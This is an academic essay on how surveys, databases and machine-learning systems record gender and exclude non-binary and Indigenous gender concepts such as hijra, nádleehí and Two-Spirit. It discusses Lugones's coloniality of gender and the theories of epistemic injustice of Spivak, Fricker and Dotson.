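# Epistemic violence and the coloniality of gender in the computational classification of people

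## How data systems record gender, and which gender concepts do not fit

Governments, companies and researchers record the gender of nearly everyone they deal with, and most of them use two values, male and female. Birth registers, school forms, hospital files and the software that guesses a customer's gender from a first name or a photograph tend to use the same two. Scholars call the underlying rule the gender binary. Under this rule, every person is either a man or a woman, and sex at birth usually determines which. Decolonial and Indigenous scholars argue that European empires spread this rule and that databases and machine-learning models continue it. People from societies that understood gender differently then find their knowledge of themselves disregarded, a harm these scholars call epistemic violence. Other writers dispute the history, the proposed remedy, or both. Much of the disagreement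 depends on how people make and handle records, and on what the genders in question are.

### What a gender field may hold

The English words "sex" and "gender" cover several different facts about a person. *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (US National Academies, 2022) defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits: genitals, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and the features that develop at puberty. These traits usually match, but not always. It cites an estimate that 1.7% of people have some intersex trait, though only about one birth in 2,000 involves visibly ambiguous genitals. Most intersex people describe their own sex as male or female, so a third option on the sex question would miss most of them.

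Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, neither or something else. Social role covers the work a person does, the kin terms others use for them, the rituals they may lead and the standing that comes with all this. Legal status is what the state has written on a birth certificate or passport, and Statistics Canada warns users of its 2021 census that a person's gender may differ from it. Such a mismatch can lead to harassment and to restrictions on travel and voting, according to the National Academies panel. Software adds perceived gender, which is only an onlooker's or listener's guess. In *Beyond the binary*, a review of speech-technology research, Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) insist on keeping perceived gender separate from the other concepts, because the only way to know someone's gender is to ask.

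For most people, the sex a doctor recorded, the gender marker on their documents and their social role match, so nobody notices which one a form records. They can differ for other people, such as hijras in India. A hijra may have a body that a doctor recorded as male, a passport with a third gender marker and a place in a household under a guru, but a column headed "gender" can hold only one of these facts.

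### From the question to the output

A gender can be lost at any of the five steps a record passes through. Someone asks a question, and a database stores the answer according to its data schema, the fixed list of fields and permitted values. An analyst then cleans the data, and a developer may use it as labels to train a model. Finally, an office or a program produces a table, a sentence or a picture.

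The wording of a survey question can leave it unclear whether the question is about sex or gender. Many American surveys include the question "Are you male or female?" The National Academies panel found that the National Health Interview Survey treats the answer as sex, the Pew Research Center treats it as gender, and the General Social Survey has called it both. Respondents have to decide what the question means, and nobody can tell afterwards what they decided. Some long-running surveys include the question only in the first interview and copy the answer forward for years.

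*A Cracked Mirror* (2026), an experiment on how people perceive gender in language models, compared participants' answers to its own gender question with the entries held by Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants. The two records differed for 34 of the 1,047 people who had both. In 24 of those cases, the person had chosen something other than male or female in the experiment, while Prolific listed them as one or the other, though a few of the 24 may have declined to answer. Both records may be correct, because Prolific's column holds sex, which Sanchez and colleagues say the platform takes from official documents. But a researcher who used only that column would have found no one in the sample listed as anything other than male or female.

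The database also has to accept the answer. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Codes for the representation of human sexes* (2022), the current edition of an international standard that dates from 1977, permits four codes: 0 for not known, 1 for male, 2 for female and 9 for not applicable. The 2022 revision added a statement that the standard provides no codes for gender identities, but a clerk whose system has only this field still cannot record one. If someone answers "nádleehí", a Diné (Navajo) term, the clerk has to enter 1, 2 or 0, and a 0 makes it look as if the information is missing. The standard states that the numbers imply no ranking and follow the predominant practices of the countries involved. A free-text field would keep the word, but someone would still have to sort the replies before counting them.

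Data cleaning removes people less visibly. *Analyzing recreational fishing effort* (Schmid, Simmons et al., 2024) surveyed Canadian anglers and received 1,689 responses. It discarded five for geographic reasons and 16 because the respondent had chosen "Other" or had not given a gender. The abstract reports that the anglers were 90% men and 10% women. The methods section discloses the exclusion, but someone who read only those percentages would not guess that the survey had offered a third answer.

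Analysts do this for a technical reason. Pollsters reweight a sample so that its make-up matches the population's. If women are 51% of the census count and 60% of the sample, for example, each woman's answers count for less. This requires the survey and the census to use the same categories. When a survey has three genders and the census has two sexes, the analyst can guess a sex for the third group, estimate how many people of each gender the population contains, or drop the respondents who do not match. Kennedy, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *He, she, they*, compare these options and recommend none of them for every case. They object to guessing on ethical grounds, because it assigns "male" or "female" to people who have just declined both. They also admit that two of them dropped such respondents in an earlier study, which they now call inappropriate.

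Asking a better gender question does not guarantee that gender-diverse people will be included in the analysis. The New Zealand survey behind *Gender Differences in the Longitudinal Relationship* replaced its two boxes with an open question, "What is your gender?" The analysts kept the 1.1% of respondents who gave transgender, non-binary or other gender-diverse answers in their overall results, but left them out of the comparison between women and men. Half of the studies reviewed in *Jurors’ perceptions of transgender victims of sexual assault* explicitly excluded gender and sexually diverse participants, which the reviewers think was probably for methodological reasons. Each such decision is easy to defend on its own, because such small groups cannot support conclusions. But if every study makes the same decision, data about these groups never accumulate.

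Software trained on data that omits some genders will omit them too. A developer who wants a program to recognise gender from speech gives it thousands of labelled recordings, and the program learns to assign one of those labels to a new voice. If the labels are "male" and "female", the program will classify every speaker as one of the two. Sanchez and colleagues read 107 papers on speech and gender or sex from a leading conference series, published between 2013 and 2023, and found that 86% treated gender as binary, mostly because the available datasets did. Listeners or other software had guessed some of the labels. Datasets can change. Common Voice, a public collection of donated recordings, offered donors two gender labels in 2021 and had added "transgender" and "non-binary" by early 2024, so two of its labels then fitted a trans woman.

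Language models learn from running text and need no gender column, but that text can also contain few references to non-binary people. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) counted more than 15 million uses of "he" in the English Wikipedia and about 4,500 of "xe", a pronoun that some non-binary people use. Most of the uses of "xe" referred to a company.

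Information about people can also be lost or distorted at the last step, when someone publishes figures or generates text. The National Congress of American Indians has called its people the "Asterisk Nation" because official tables so often print an asterisk where their figure should be, partly because samples are small. *Gender reporting across regions and time in psychological studies* (Chen, 2026) examined 699 studies from one prominent journal and found that 17.2% reported non-binary identities, with the share rising from 9.6% in 2019 to 33% in 2024. The rise looks real, but the measure is broad because it counts "undisclosed" as a non-binary report. That was the most common term, appearing in 41 articles, while only 17 used the word "non-binary". Generated text can misrepresent a concept even when the input includes it. Respondents to a survey by Dev and colleagues pointed out that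 machine translation turned *kathoey*, an accepted Thai word, into a derogatory English one.

### Forty people in ten thousand

A hypothetical district of 10,000 people shows how much information each way of handling gender data loses. The district has 4,930 men, 5,000 women, 40 people who hold a gender specific to one local community, and 30 others who are non-binary in the usual English sense. Clinics have at some time turned away half of the 40, three of the 30, and 1% each of the men and the women.

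| Treatment | Male / men | Female / women | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual population | 4,930 | 5,000 | 40 + 30 | 10,000 |
| Forced male/female field | 4,975 | 5,025 | none | 10,000 |
| "Other" box | 4,930 | 5,000 | 70 | 10,000 |
| "Other" dropped in cleaning | 4,930 | 5,000 | none | 9,930 |
| "Other" merged for publication | 4,963 | 5,037 | none | 10,000 |

If 30 of the 40 tick "male" and ten tick "female" under the forced field, and the other 30 split evenly, the totals shift by less than half a percentage point. Routine checks would not flag this shift, and later analysis cannot undo it because the information was never recorded.

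An "other" box works better, at least if everyone concerned is willing to tick it. This residual category counts the people whom the named values leave out, but doesn't record which group they belong to. An analyst sees that 23 of 70 people (33%) have been turned away from a clinic, but not that the rate is 50% in one group and 10% in the other. A health office that acted on the combined rate would not know which community to visit.

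For the merger, the example uses a Statistics Canada method described in *A Safe and Inclusive Approach to Disseminating Statistical Information* (Girard and Ménard, 2025). The office randomly assigns each person in the small group to one of two published categories, "Men+" and "Women+", with odds that can follow the local ratio of men to women. Here one draw puts 33 people in the first and 37 in the second. If the clinic refusals divide 11 and 12, the published rate is about 1.2% in both categories, and a problem that affects half of a community appears as only a fifth of a percentage point. The merger protects privacy, since a table showing three such people in a village could expose them to their neighbours. Unlike the forced field, it can also be reversed, because the office's own file still identifies the 70. The file identifies the 40 as a group only if someone also stored what they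 call themselves.

### Gender concepts and their translation

Adding the missing name to the list would sometimes be enough. But several of the concepts at issue combine identity with ritual duties, kinship or an occupation, and a value in a gender column records only part of them.

English writers often describe hijras, a South Asian community, as a third gender. *Blessing, not begging*, Ghosh's ethnography from West Bengal, describes hierarchical, family-like households called *gharanas*, each under a guru. A main livelihood is *badhai*, in which hijras perform at births and weddings, give blessings and collect alms. Ghosh worked mainly with kotis, a related group who call themselves hijras when they perform such rituals and share their income with the guru. Some kotis are also husbands and fathers. A koti might fill in a form differently at a ceremony than at home, and be truthful both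 times. India's official category for all of these people is "transgender", an umbrella term that covers distinct identities.

Among the Diné (Navajo) of the south-western United States, *nádleehí* (also spelt *nádleeh*) means roughly "one who changes". *Of Two-Spirit and Indigenous Queerness* (Côté-Saucier, 2025) describes a system in which work mattered a great deal. A child who took to the occupations and behaviour of the other gender became nádleehí, and elders would often steer such children towards spiritual, leadership or mediating roles. One person became nádleehí after their mother's death, to mother their younger siblings. Specialists disagree on how many genders this makes. The Diné scholar Wesley Thomas counts five, because he separates male-bodied, female-bodied and intersex nádleehí; another researcher counts three. Elton Naswood, a Navajo advocate interviewed by the journalist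 Luna Reyna for the Indigenous news outlet ICT, speaks of six to nine. Nádleehí also describe themselves differently. One told an ethnographer that she was a complete woman, another that they were a "queen" and not a woman.

Adding a third gender option to a form would not capture the Inuit concept of *sipiniq*, and "third gender" would be a mistranslation. On Côté-Saucier's account, Inuit society has two genders, but a family may assign one of them to a newborn because the child reincarnates a particular relative. A boy in whom the family recognises his grandmother may bear her name, hear his parents call him "grandmother" and grow up as a girl until puberty, when he can keep that gender or change. A male/female field could record such a person's social gender correctly at every age without recording what makes them sipiniq.

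Unlike all of these, Two-Spirit is a recent English term, which Indigenous people adopted in 1990 at an intertribal conference in Winnipeg. Reyna credits it to Myra Laramee, who is Cree, and traces it to the Anishinaabe phrase *niizh manidoowag*. It replaced "berdache", an insulting word that anthropologists had used. Outsiders often take it for a translation of "non-binary", but a Two-Spirit person may be gay, lesbian or bisexual, and for many the word also implies duties to a community, so the term does not fit well in a column that records only gender. Naswood avoids it at home on the Navajo Nation, where a literal translation suggests a good spirit and a bad one. The National Academies panel calls it a placeholder for the terms of particular nations and reports the complaint that it erases their separate histories. The panel still defends it as a way for people to be counted in Western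 data at all. Some who use the word also see it as a placeholder, including the illustrator Vaquero Azul, who told Reyna that it works until he finds a term in his own ancestral languages.

A rough translation can be useful, provided nobody mistakes it for the original. Dev and colleagues sensibly limited their claims, acknowledging that their English framework could not accurately describe identities such as the muxes of Oaxaca, Mexico. Database designers seldom have that option because they must choose a list of categories, and in choosing it they decide which differences the database records.

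People take four main positions on that decision. Decolonial critics, among them the Muscogee scholar Roger Kuhn, whom Reyna quotes, hold that colonialism imposed rigid binaries on Indigenous people, and they distrust the classification itself. Advocates of more categories start from the National Academies panel's first principle, that people deserve to count and be counted. Others want records to show sex at birth, with only two options, and some of them, as Girard and Ménard note, appeal to continuity with older data. Those who argue for Indigenous authority care most about who governs the data, and tribes in the United States have in recent years used their sovereign powers over research on their lands and members. The four groups disagree about whether colonial rule imposed binary gender, and whether automated gender classification continues colonial measurement or merely resembles it.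 They also disagree about what language and image models do with genders outside the binary, and whether official recognition of a third category, as in India, repairs the harm.

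## The coloniality of gender: what Lugones argued

The claim that colonial rule created the gender binary owes much to the Argentine philosopher María Lugones (1944–2020), who called her thesis the coloniality of gender. She set it out in *Heterosexualism and the Colonial/Modern Gender System* (2007) and revised it in *Toward a Decolonial Feminism* (2010). She argued that colonisers largely regarded the people they conquered as animals, which have a sex but no gender, and kept the status of man or woman for themselves. Short summaries, including some in computing research, usually omit this and say only that Europeans had two genders and forced everyone else into them.

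### Quijano's account of race

Lugones started from the work of the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who introduced the term "coloniality of power" for a ranking of peoples by race that began with the conquest of the Americas and has outlasted colonial government. His essay *Questioning “Race”*, first published in Spanish in 1999, called race the most efficient instrument of social domination of the past 500 years. In his account, the first "race" was the "Indians", whom their mainly Castilian conquerors set apart from themselves. Skin colour became the marker later, and "white" became an identity only in the eighteenth century, among Anglo-Americans who were institutionalising slavery.

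As Lugones summarises the theory, the classification shaped work as well as prejudice. Wage labour went almost exclusively to white Europeans, while others worked as slaves or serfs. The classification also came with a way of knowing, which is the part of the theory most relevant to databases. Quijano dated this way of knowing to the seventeenth century. In it, people valued measurement and quantification because these helped them control nature and one another.

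Quijano thought that sex had a basis in biology but race did not. He rejected some writers' suggestion that colour is to race as sex is to gender. Sex, he argued, is real, a subsystem of the body comparable to the circulation of the blood, whereas skin colour has nothing to do with how any organ works. He therefore saw gender as a social construct with a biological starting point. He also held that men had dominated women long before 1492. In his account, colonialism deepened that domination by linking it to race, and it placed women of the dominant races above both the women and the men of the others.

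Lugones accepted Quijano's account of race but criticized his account of sex. Quijano had described colonial sexual arrangements largely in terms of access to women. In his description, white men had free access to Black and Indian women, while European wives were expected to be faithful. Lugones objected that he assumed that men compete for women, that sexual relations are heterosexual, and that bodies are naturally of two kinds. In *María Lugones, 1944-2020*, an obituary by Vergès (2021), the charge is that Quijano had accepted a patriarchal and Eurocentric understanding of gender without hesitation.

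Lugones based her point about bodies on the legal scholar Julie Greenberg's work on intersex people in American law. Greenberg found that doctors turned infants with XY chromosomes and an "inadequate" penis into girls, because they thought a man had to be able to penetrate a vagina and urinate standing up. They assigned XX infants as girls because they thought a woman's essence was the ability to bear children. The deciding test for sex had also changed over time, from the presence of ovaries to a mixture of chromosomes and genitals. Lugones concluded that ideas about gender come first and determine which bodily traits count as sex.

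I think the evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

Greenberg's cases show that doctors and courts settle unclear cases by social standards, and Quijano could have granted this without giving up the distinction itself. Lugones returned to the matter in a 2010 note, pointing out that a person who contributes sperm to a conception may be intersex, so the two reproductive roles do not sort every person into two sexes. This is a good argument against the rule that everyone must be one or the other, but it does not show that colonisers invented the difference.

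### The light side and the dark side

Lugones began her 2007 paper by asking why men whom colonialism had degraded were so often indifferent to violence against women of colour. Theorists of race had tended to treat gender as natural, and white feminists had written as if all women were white, so neither group was well placed to explain this indifference. She argued that colonialism produced a single gender system with two sides, and that some colonised men collaborated with it.

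The light side, as Lugones called it, ordered the lives of white bourgeois Europeans. It recognised two sexes, made heterosexuality compulsory and put men in charge. White bourgeois women were supposed to be sexually pure, passive, and weak in mind and body. Their role was to reproduce their class and race, and men excluded them from public authority, the production of knowledge and most control over property. Lugones did not consider this position a privilege that should be extended to anyone else.

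The colonised lived on the dark side, where Europeans did not necessarily see two sexes. Travellers' tales described distant lands where men's breasts flowed with milk, and colonisers imagined Indigenous Americans as hermaphrodites. Colonisers raped the people they ruled and worked many of them to death. Lugones reproduces a description of forty enslaved women in the American South walking to the cotton fields, each with a hoe over her shoulder. An old driver with a whip leads them, and a white overseer follows on a pony. Nobody thought of these women as fragile, although fragility was supposed to make someone a woman. Lugones calls them "sexually marked as female, but without the characteristics of femininity".

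According to Lugones, colonisers sometimes turned colonised females into "various modified versions of 'women'" when it suited them. These females were subordinated as women but given none of the protection. This is why she wrote that "Colonialism did not impose precolonial, European gender arrangements on the colonized." It created a new system with different arrangements for colonisers and colonised, and the European arrangements took their modern form in the same process. She admitted that her account was incomplete because she had not yet worked out where to place white servants, miners and prostitutes, who did not clearly belong to either side.

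Lugones argued that race and gender cannot be analysed separately because each helped to make the other. Slaveholders treated enslaved women as Black partly by denying them womanhood, and being a white woman partly meant not being treated as they were. Lugones drew on Kimberlé Crenshaw and other feminists of colour, who had shown that "woman" tends to mean white women and "Black" tends to mean Black men, so that both terms leave out Black women. A table that crosses race with gender has a cell for Black women and can show that they are paid less or arrested more. But its readers are likely to assume that "woman" means the same thing in every row, an assumption Lugones rejected.

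### "Colonized woman" as an empty category

In 2010 Lugones moved the division between human and non-human to the centre of the theory. She argued that colonisers treated the difference between men and women as a sign of humanity: "Only the civilized are men or women." They saw the colonised as male and female only in the way that livestock are. They judged colonised males by the standard of a man and colonised females by that of a woman, found both deficient, and used this judgement to excuse cruelty. They did not intend the colonised to meet these standards. In their view, the colonised could not become men and women without a change in their nature.

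The category "colonized woman" is therefore empty. Lugones wrote that "no women are colonized; no colonized females are women." When Sojourner Truth, who had been enslaved, asked a women's convention in Ohio in 1851 "Ain't I a woman?", the colonial answer was no. Lugones's claim is about how colonisers classified people, so one can accept it and still think that Truth was a woman.

Lugones traced the emptiness to what she called "categorial" logic, which divides the world into categories that are internally uniform and separable from one another. Each category then takes its meaning from its dominant members. A data schema is similar, at least in requiring values that do not overlap, although Lugones did not discuss databases in either paper.

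The later paper also changed Lugones's account of sex. In the 2007 account, the colonised were "not necessarily" divided into two sexes. In the 2010 account, they were divided into males and females, and Lugones described sex as well as gender as a colonial imposition. Her example was Mesoamericans, who in her view had understood sex as a fluid duality until colonisers made each of them either male or female. The later account therefore does contain an imposed binary, but it is one of sex, since colonisers classed people as male or female while refusing to call them men or women.

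Leo (2020), in *The Colonial/Modern [Cis]Gender System and Trans World Traveling*, criticised a gap in that revision. European observers could not always sort the people they met into males and females. The fur trader Alexander Henry described Ozaawindib, the child of an Ojibwe chief, as "a curious compound between a man and a woman", and another writer who met Ozaawindib used "she". Leo, a Cherokee and Sephardic Jewish non-binary philosopher, argues that colonisers marked such people for elimination, and that Lugones made them invisible by speaking only of colonised males and females. The records about Ozaawindib fit the 2007 version better than the 2010 one, but they don't establish how common such confusion was.

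### Resistance and the problem of translation

Lugones thought that colonisers never completely remade the people they colonised. A colonised person lived with two understandings of the self at once, the coloniser's and the one their own community kept alive, and she called this divided position the "fractured locus". Resistance started from this position, often in ordinary practices that a community shared and outsiders hardly noticed.

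Lugones's main example came from a conversation with Filomena Miranda, an Aymara woman in Bolivia who was preparing to help govern her community with her sister. Dictionaries translate the Aymara words *chacha* and *warmi* as "man" and "woman". The sister would take their father's place and so be *chacha* twice, through him and because the community itself is *chacha*. Miranda would take their mother's place and be both *chacha* and *warmi*. The words here depend on kinship, office and communal land, and translating *chacha* as "man" would make the sister a man twice. Lugones argued that such translations destroy the evidence that people ever organised life differently.

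Lugones advised against looking for original Indigenous genders beneath the colonial ones. She wrote that there is no uncolonised version of gender to find, because "'gender' does not travel away from colonial modernity". Asking how many genders the Aymara had assumes that they had genders. She argued that researchers should begin with a people's understanding of the world and bracket "man" and "woman". *Gender and Universality in Colonial Methodology* (2020), a late paper by Lugones, continues this argument by denying that the gender system is universal.

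The warning is in tension with the evidence of the 2007 paper, which cites the writer Paula Gunn Allen for the claim that many Native American peoples recognised more than two genders. If gender is a colonial concept, those peoples had roles that English speakers have since called genders, and the same would apply to nádleehí. It seems high-handed to tell Diné people who speak of several genders that they have adopted the coloniser's concept, when they may have changed its meaning by using it. Leo makes a version of this objection, arguing that Two-Spirit people and trans people of colour have remade gender for their own purposes, and that a theory that sets gender aside may leave them no position from which to speak.

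DiPietro (2024), in *Coloniality of Gender*, treats the theory as assuming that several gender systems coexist, and allows for hierarchies that existed before conquest as well as those that colonisers brought. This reading is easier to reconcile with history, but it somewhat weakens the bolder claim that Europeans introduced gender itself.

### Do databases "impose the colonial binary"?

*Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a paper on gender in information access research, makes the usual claim. It calls binary genders "the endpoint of processes of centuries of European colonization" and adds that they erase the genders of Indigenous and non-Western societies. The same sentence describes gender as "necessarily raced", which is close to Lugones, but it omits her idea that colonisers refused to count most people as men or women.

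Specialists can also conflate the two ideas. Meda Calderon, in *Decolonial Movidas*, writes that colonisation imposed a gender binary on colonised peoples, and soon afterwards that reading gender onto those peoples hides their dehumanisation. Lugones's papers support both statements if gender as a standard is distinguished from gender as a status. Colonisers imposed "man" and "woman" as the standard for judging everyone, but denied that status to most of the people they judged. Lugones acknowledged that, over time, colonised communities also came under pressure to adopt the division themselves, because it had become a mark of citizenship and membership in civil society.

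A form with two boxes most resembles that last development, because an applicant who has to be a man or a woman to get a passport is meeting a condition of membership. It does not resemble the denial of gender, since it offers the same two values to settlers and to the people they colonised. This is also true of a field labelled "sex", because the ISO codes for male and female apply to everybody, even though sex was all that colonisers granted the colonised in the 2010 account. To show that a database continues the system Lugones described, a critic would need evidence that the same field works differently by race, in whose answers officials overrule, whom software misreads, or who gains any protection from being recorded as "female".

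The theory is also hard to test. Lugones allowed that colonisers either denied people gender or imposed it, whichever suited them, so evidence of either policy supports the theory. Empires may well have behaved this way, but a historian testing the theory has to specify in advance where each policy should appear and why. A separate weakness is that the theory's account of life before conquest relies heavily on Allen and on Oyèrónkẹ́ Oyěwùmí's work on the Yoruba, both of which other scholars dispute. The argument about the women in the cotton field requires only that slaveholders had one idea of womanhood for their wives and another for the women they owned, so it doesn't depend on either source.

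### What a third value would change

Lugones gives reasons to doubt that adding a third value to a gender field would help. She cites the scholar Michael Horswell, who uses "third gender" for a break with the two-way division and warns that the phrase does not mean there are three genders. A designer who adds a box labelled "third gender" treats the phrase as if it did. The new category would also be subject to categorial logic, so its most powerful members could come to define it, as white women had defined "woman". In *Colonial Gender Continuum*, Salas-SantaCruz (2024) makes a related argument that colonialist practices shape what people understand by the word "transgender".

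Lugones did not want the colonised to gain parity within the hierarchy, because she thought its idea of a human being was itself bound up with violence. By that reasoning, officially recognising a third kind of person would admit more people to a ranking that should be abolished.

Lugones said explicitly that she was not asking anyone to stop seeing the division between men and women, because ignoring it would hide the harm. She also noted that Bolivian communities use the words "man" and "woman" every day. Her argument is therefore not advice to leave people uncounted. In the hypothetical district of 10,000 people, a named value would let the health office find the community that clinics turn away, whether or not "gender" is the right heading for the column. A named value would do less for Miranda's sister. She could accurately tick "woman" on a Bolivian census form, but no extra box would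 record that she is *chacha* twice, because that depends on whose place she takes and in which community.

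## Epistemic violence: how a category can silence or discredit what people know

The charge that databases commit epistemic violence, meaning harm to people as knowers, needs more support than a list of wrong labels. A wrong label may hide nothing if everyone who deals with the person knows better. Even a correct label can hide what a community knows, as "woman" does for Filomena Miranda's sister. Most of the vocabulary for discussing epistemic violence comes from Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, Miranda Fricker and Kristie Dotson, who disagree about what has gone wrong when nobody takes in what a person knows.

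### Spivak and the colonial archive

The Indian literary theorist Spivak popularised the phrase "epistemic violence" in her essay *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988). She used it to mean the long, scattered project by which an empire made colonised people into objects of its own knowledge. One example was the British codification of Hindu law. "Subaltern" is the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's word for people shut out of power, and Spivak applied it to groups such as the illiterate peasants of colonial India.

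Spivak's main case is *sati*, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, which the British banned in Bengal in 1829. The British described the ban as a rescue, which she summed up as "White men are saving brown women from brown men." Indian defenders of the custom answered that the women had wanted to die. Neither side left any testimony from the widows. The East India Company's police counted and listed the dead, but the clerks garbled the women's names, and Spivak thought nobody could reconstruct a voice from such lists.

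The essay ends with Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a teenager who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. She belonged to a group fighting for independence and could not bring herself to carry out an assassination it had entrusted to her. As Spivak reads the case, Bhaduri knew that people would suspect an illicit pregnancy, so she waited until she was menstruating. Her family later attributed the death to an illicit love affair anyway. Spivak concluded that "the subaltern cannot speak", a remark she later called inadvisable. She meant that a message like Bhaduri's also needs someone able to receive it, not that such people are mute.

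Spivak's essay is about an empire and its archive, so it is hard to apply to a single form used in one office. It also offers no test for distinguishing a silence produced by power from an ordinary gap in the records.

### Fricker's two injustices

Fricker, a British philosopher, was more interested in everyday exchanges. Her *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) named two ways of wronging someone as a knower. One, testimonial injustice, occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her central example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite the evidence. For Fricker, a prejudice resists counter-evidence because its holder has some emotional investment in it, so an honest mistake about a speaker is not testimonial injustice. She also described a pre-emptive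 version, in which people expect so little of a group's word that they never ask for it.

Hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice concerns the concepts people have available. In Fricker's example, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly groped her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, an official needed a reason to write on the form, and Wood, at a loss to describe what had happened, said her reasons were personal. The office rejected her claim. Women who met to discuss such experiences then coined the term "sexual harassment".

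Lacking a word is not in itself an injustice. A person with a disease that no doctor has yet described also cannot explain their behaviour, but Fricker regarded this as bad luck. Wood's case was different because men had dominated the professions in which people form shared concepts, such as law, journalism and politics. Fricker called this situation "hermeneutical marginalisation". It can cause harm even if no individual has done anything wrong.

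### Dotson on quieting and smothering

The American philosopher Dotson took the term "epistemic violence" from Spivak and narrowed its meaning. Speakers depend on their hearers, because they cannot inform an audience that will not or cannot take in what they say. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, Dotson (2011) defined epistemic violence as a hearer's failure to meet that dependence because of "pernicious ignorance", meaning ignorance that is predictable and, in the circumstances, harmful. The hearer need not be prejudiced, in Fricker's sense, or intend any harm.

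Dotson distinguished two practices. Testimonial quieting happens when an audience "fails to identify a speaker as a knower," a phrase The Feminist Wire quoted when it interviewed her. Testimonial smothering happens when speakers cut their testimony down to what the audience has shown it can handle. She set three conditions for smothering: the content is risky for the speaker, the audience has shown that it would not understand, and this incompetence comes, or appears to come, from pernicious ignorance.

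One of her examples is Cassandra Byers Harvin, a Black writer. A white woman in a library asked Harvin about her work, and Harvin replied that she was researching how to raise Black sons in American society. The woman asked how that differed from raising white sons, in a tone that implied it did not, and Harvin pretended to be short of time. Nobody had told her to be quiet, and an onlooker would have seen a polite conversation come to an end.

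### Are the concepts missing, or does nobody use them?

Wood and the official both lacked the concept of sexual harassment, whereas Harvin knew exactly what she would have said. In *A Cautionary Tale* (2012), Dotson used this contrast to argue that Fricker had written as if a society had only one stock of concepts. Marginalised groups often have their own concepts, which work well within the group. Contributory injustice, in Dotson's term, occurs when a hearer keeps using prejudiced concepts although better ones are available, and so prevents a speaker from contributing to shared knowledge. She drew on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who had called this kind of refusal "willful hermeneutical ignorance".

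The criticism may be a little unfair to Fricker. According to *Speak No Evil*, an article on hermeneutical injustice, her original description was open to several readings, including Dotson's. In 2016 Fricker discussed intermediate cases, in which a group understands its experience well but cannot convey it to outsiders. The two accounts still differ about responsibility, because hermeneutical injustice has no culprit and contributory injustice does.

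A concept can also exist in a community without reaching all its members. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, studied how LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan use social media, starting with interviews with ten of them. They distinguish forming a concept from gaining access to it and from applying it in a particular situation. For example, Taiwanese asexual people have written plenty of material explaining asexuality, but the general public has hardly absorbed it. Vaquero Azul, the illustrator who calls himself Two-Spirit until he finds a word in his ancestral languages, has a problem of access. The word may well exist, or may have existed before colonial schooling kept people from passing it down to him.

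These cases need different remedies. Wood needed a new word, but Harvin did not, and a glossary might not have helped the woman who questioned Harvin if that woman did not want to know. Dotson (2014), in *Conceptualizing Epistemic Oppression*, went further and argued that some exclusions from knowledge do not reduce to social and political ones. On that view, a group could gain political power and still find that established concepts do not accommodate what it knows.

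### A form with two boxes

Suppose a Two-Spirit patient comes to a clinic whose intake form has two boxes, male and female. The patient leaves both blank and writes "Two-Spirit" next to them.

The receptionist reads the note, decides that the patient is being difficult and enters "male". If a prejudice about Indigenous or gender-diverse people led to that judgement, this is what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. Dotson would call it quieting, because the receptionist has not treated the patient as someone who knows. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (Ajmani, Bhatt and Devito, 2025) gives the refusal to believe trans people about their own gender as a common example of testimonial injustice.

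The same entry can have a more innocent explanation. A receptionist may believe the patient entirely and enter "male" because the software does not accept a blank field. The patient's statement is lost, but nobody has discredited it. Or the laboratory may need to know about the patient's body to interpret a blood test. In that case, the receptionist wanted a different fact, and the question on the form was badly worded.

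At the next visit the patient ticks "male" and says nothing. This is smothering if it meets Dotson's three conditions, for example because the patient expects gossip or worse care, the staff have already shown that they do not understand, and their failure to understand comes from predictable and harmful ignorance. A patient who thinks that staff giving flu vaccinations don't need to know their gender has not been smothered. Both patients have the same database entry as a man who ticked "male" because he is one. A clinic manager therefore learns very little from finding no complaints or unusual answers, and a critic cannot assume that the silence is smothering. Someone, preferably a person the patients trust, would have to ask them why they answered as they did.

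In another version, the staff are willing to listen but have never heard of Two-Spirit people. This is one of Fricker's intermediate cases, because the patient has the concept and the staff do not. In a textbook case of hermeneutical injustice, the patient would lack the concept too, as might happen to someone adopted by a non-Indigenous family and raised far from their nation. The intermediate case is an injustice only if the staff's ignorance has an unjust cause, such as the exclusion of Indigenous people from medical training and from the committees that design forms. A nurse who has just arrived from abroad may be blameless, but the patient may be harmed just as much.

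Staff may also know the word but misunderstand it. Dominik (2025) distinguishes failing to grasp a minority's concept from misinterpretation, in which the majority uses the same name for a different concept. A doctor who takes "Two-Spirit" to mean "gay" is misinterpreting the term, and is less likely to ask about it than a colleague who is puzzled by it, because the doctor thinks there is nothing left to learn.

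Finally, the staff commit contributory injustice, because they could learn but do not. A local Indigenous health organisation has offered training, a patient has complained, and the software supplier has offered to add a field at no charge. The manager has not acted on any of this because two boxes are simpler. The accusation depends on these details, since without them the staff might simply have had no opportunity to learn. The manager might say that patients are welcome to explain themselves at the desk. But this makes every Two-Spirit patient an unpaid teacher, often while they are ill, which philosophers call epistemic exploitation.

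### From the clinic to AI

*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) adopts a typology of violence from *Resisting AI* (2022), a book by the computing scholar Dan McQuillan. Bureaucratic violence occurs when governments hand decisions or surveillance to AI systems, which then hold arbitrary power over people's daily affairs. Epistemic violence means that a group's experience becomes known only through knowledge produced at a "distant colonial centre". Hermeneutic violence occurs when a system's output overrides a person's own interpretation and disqualifies them as a knower. If the clinic's software guessed a patient's gender from a first name and staff trusted the guess over the patient, Mollema would call that hermeneutic violence. Fricker would probably call it testimonial injustice, even though "hermeneutic violence" sounds closer to her term "hermeneutical injustice".

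Mollema gives misgendering as an example of epistemic violence, but it does not obviously meet the definition. One wrong guess about one person does not make outsiders the only source of knowledge about a group. Misgendering might have that effect if officials, researchers and journalists all relied on the same guesses and consulted nothing else, but someone would have to show that they do.

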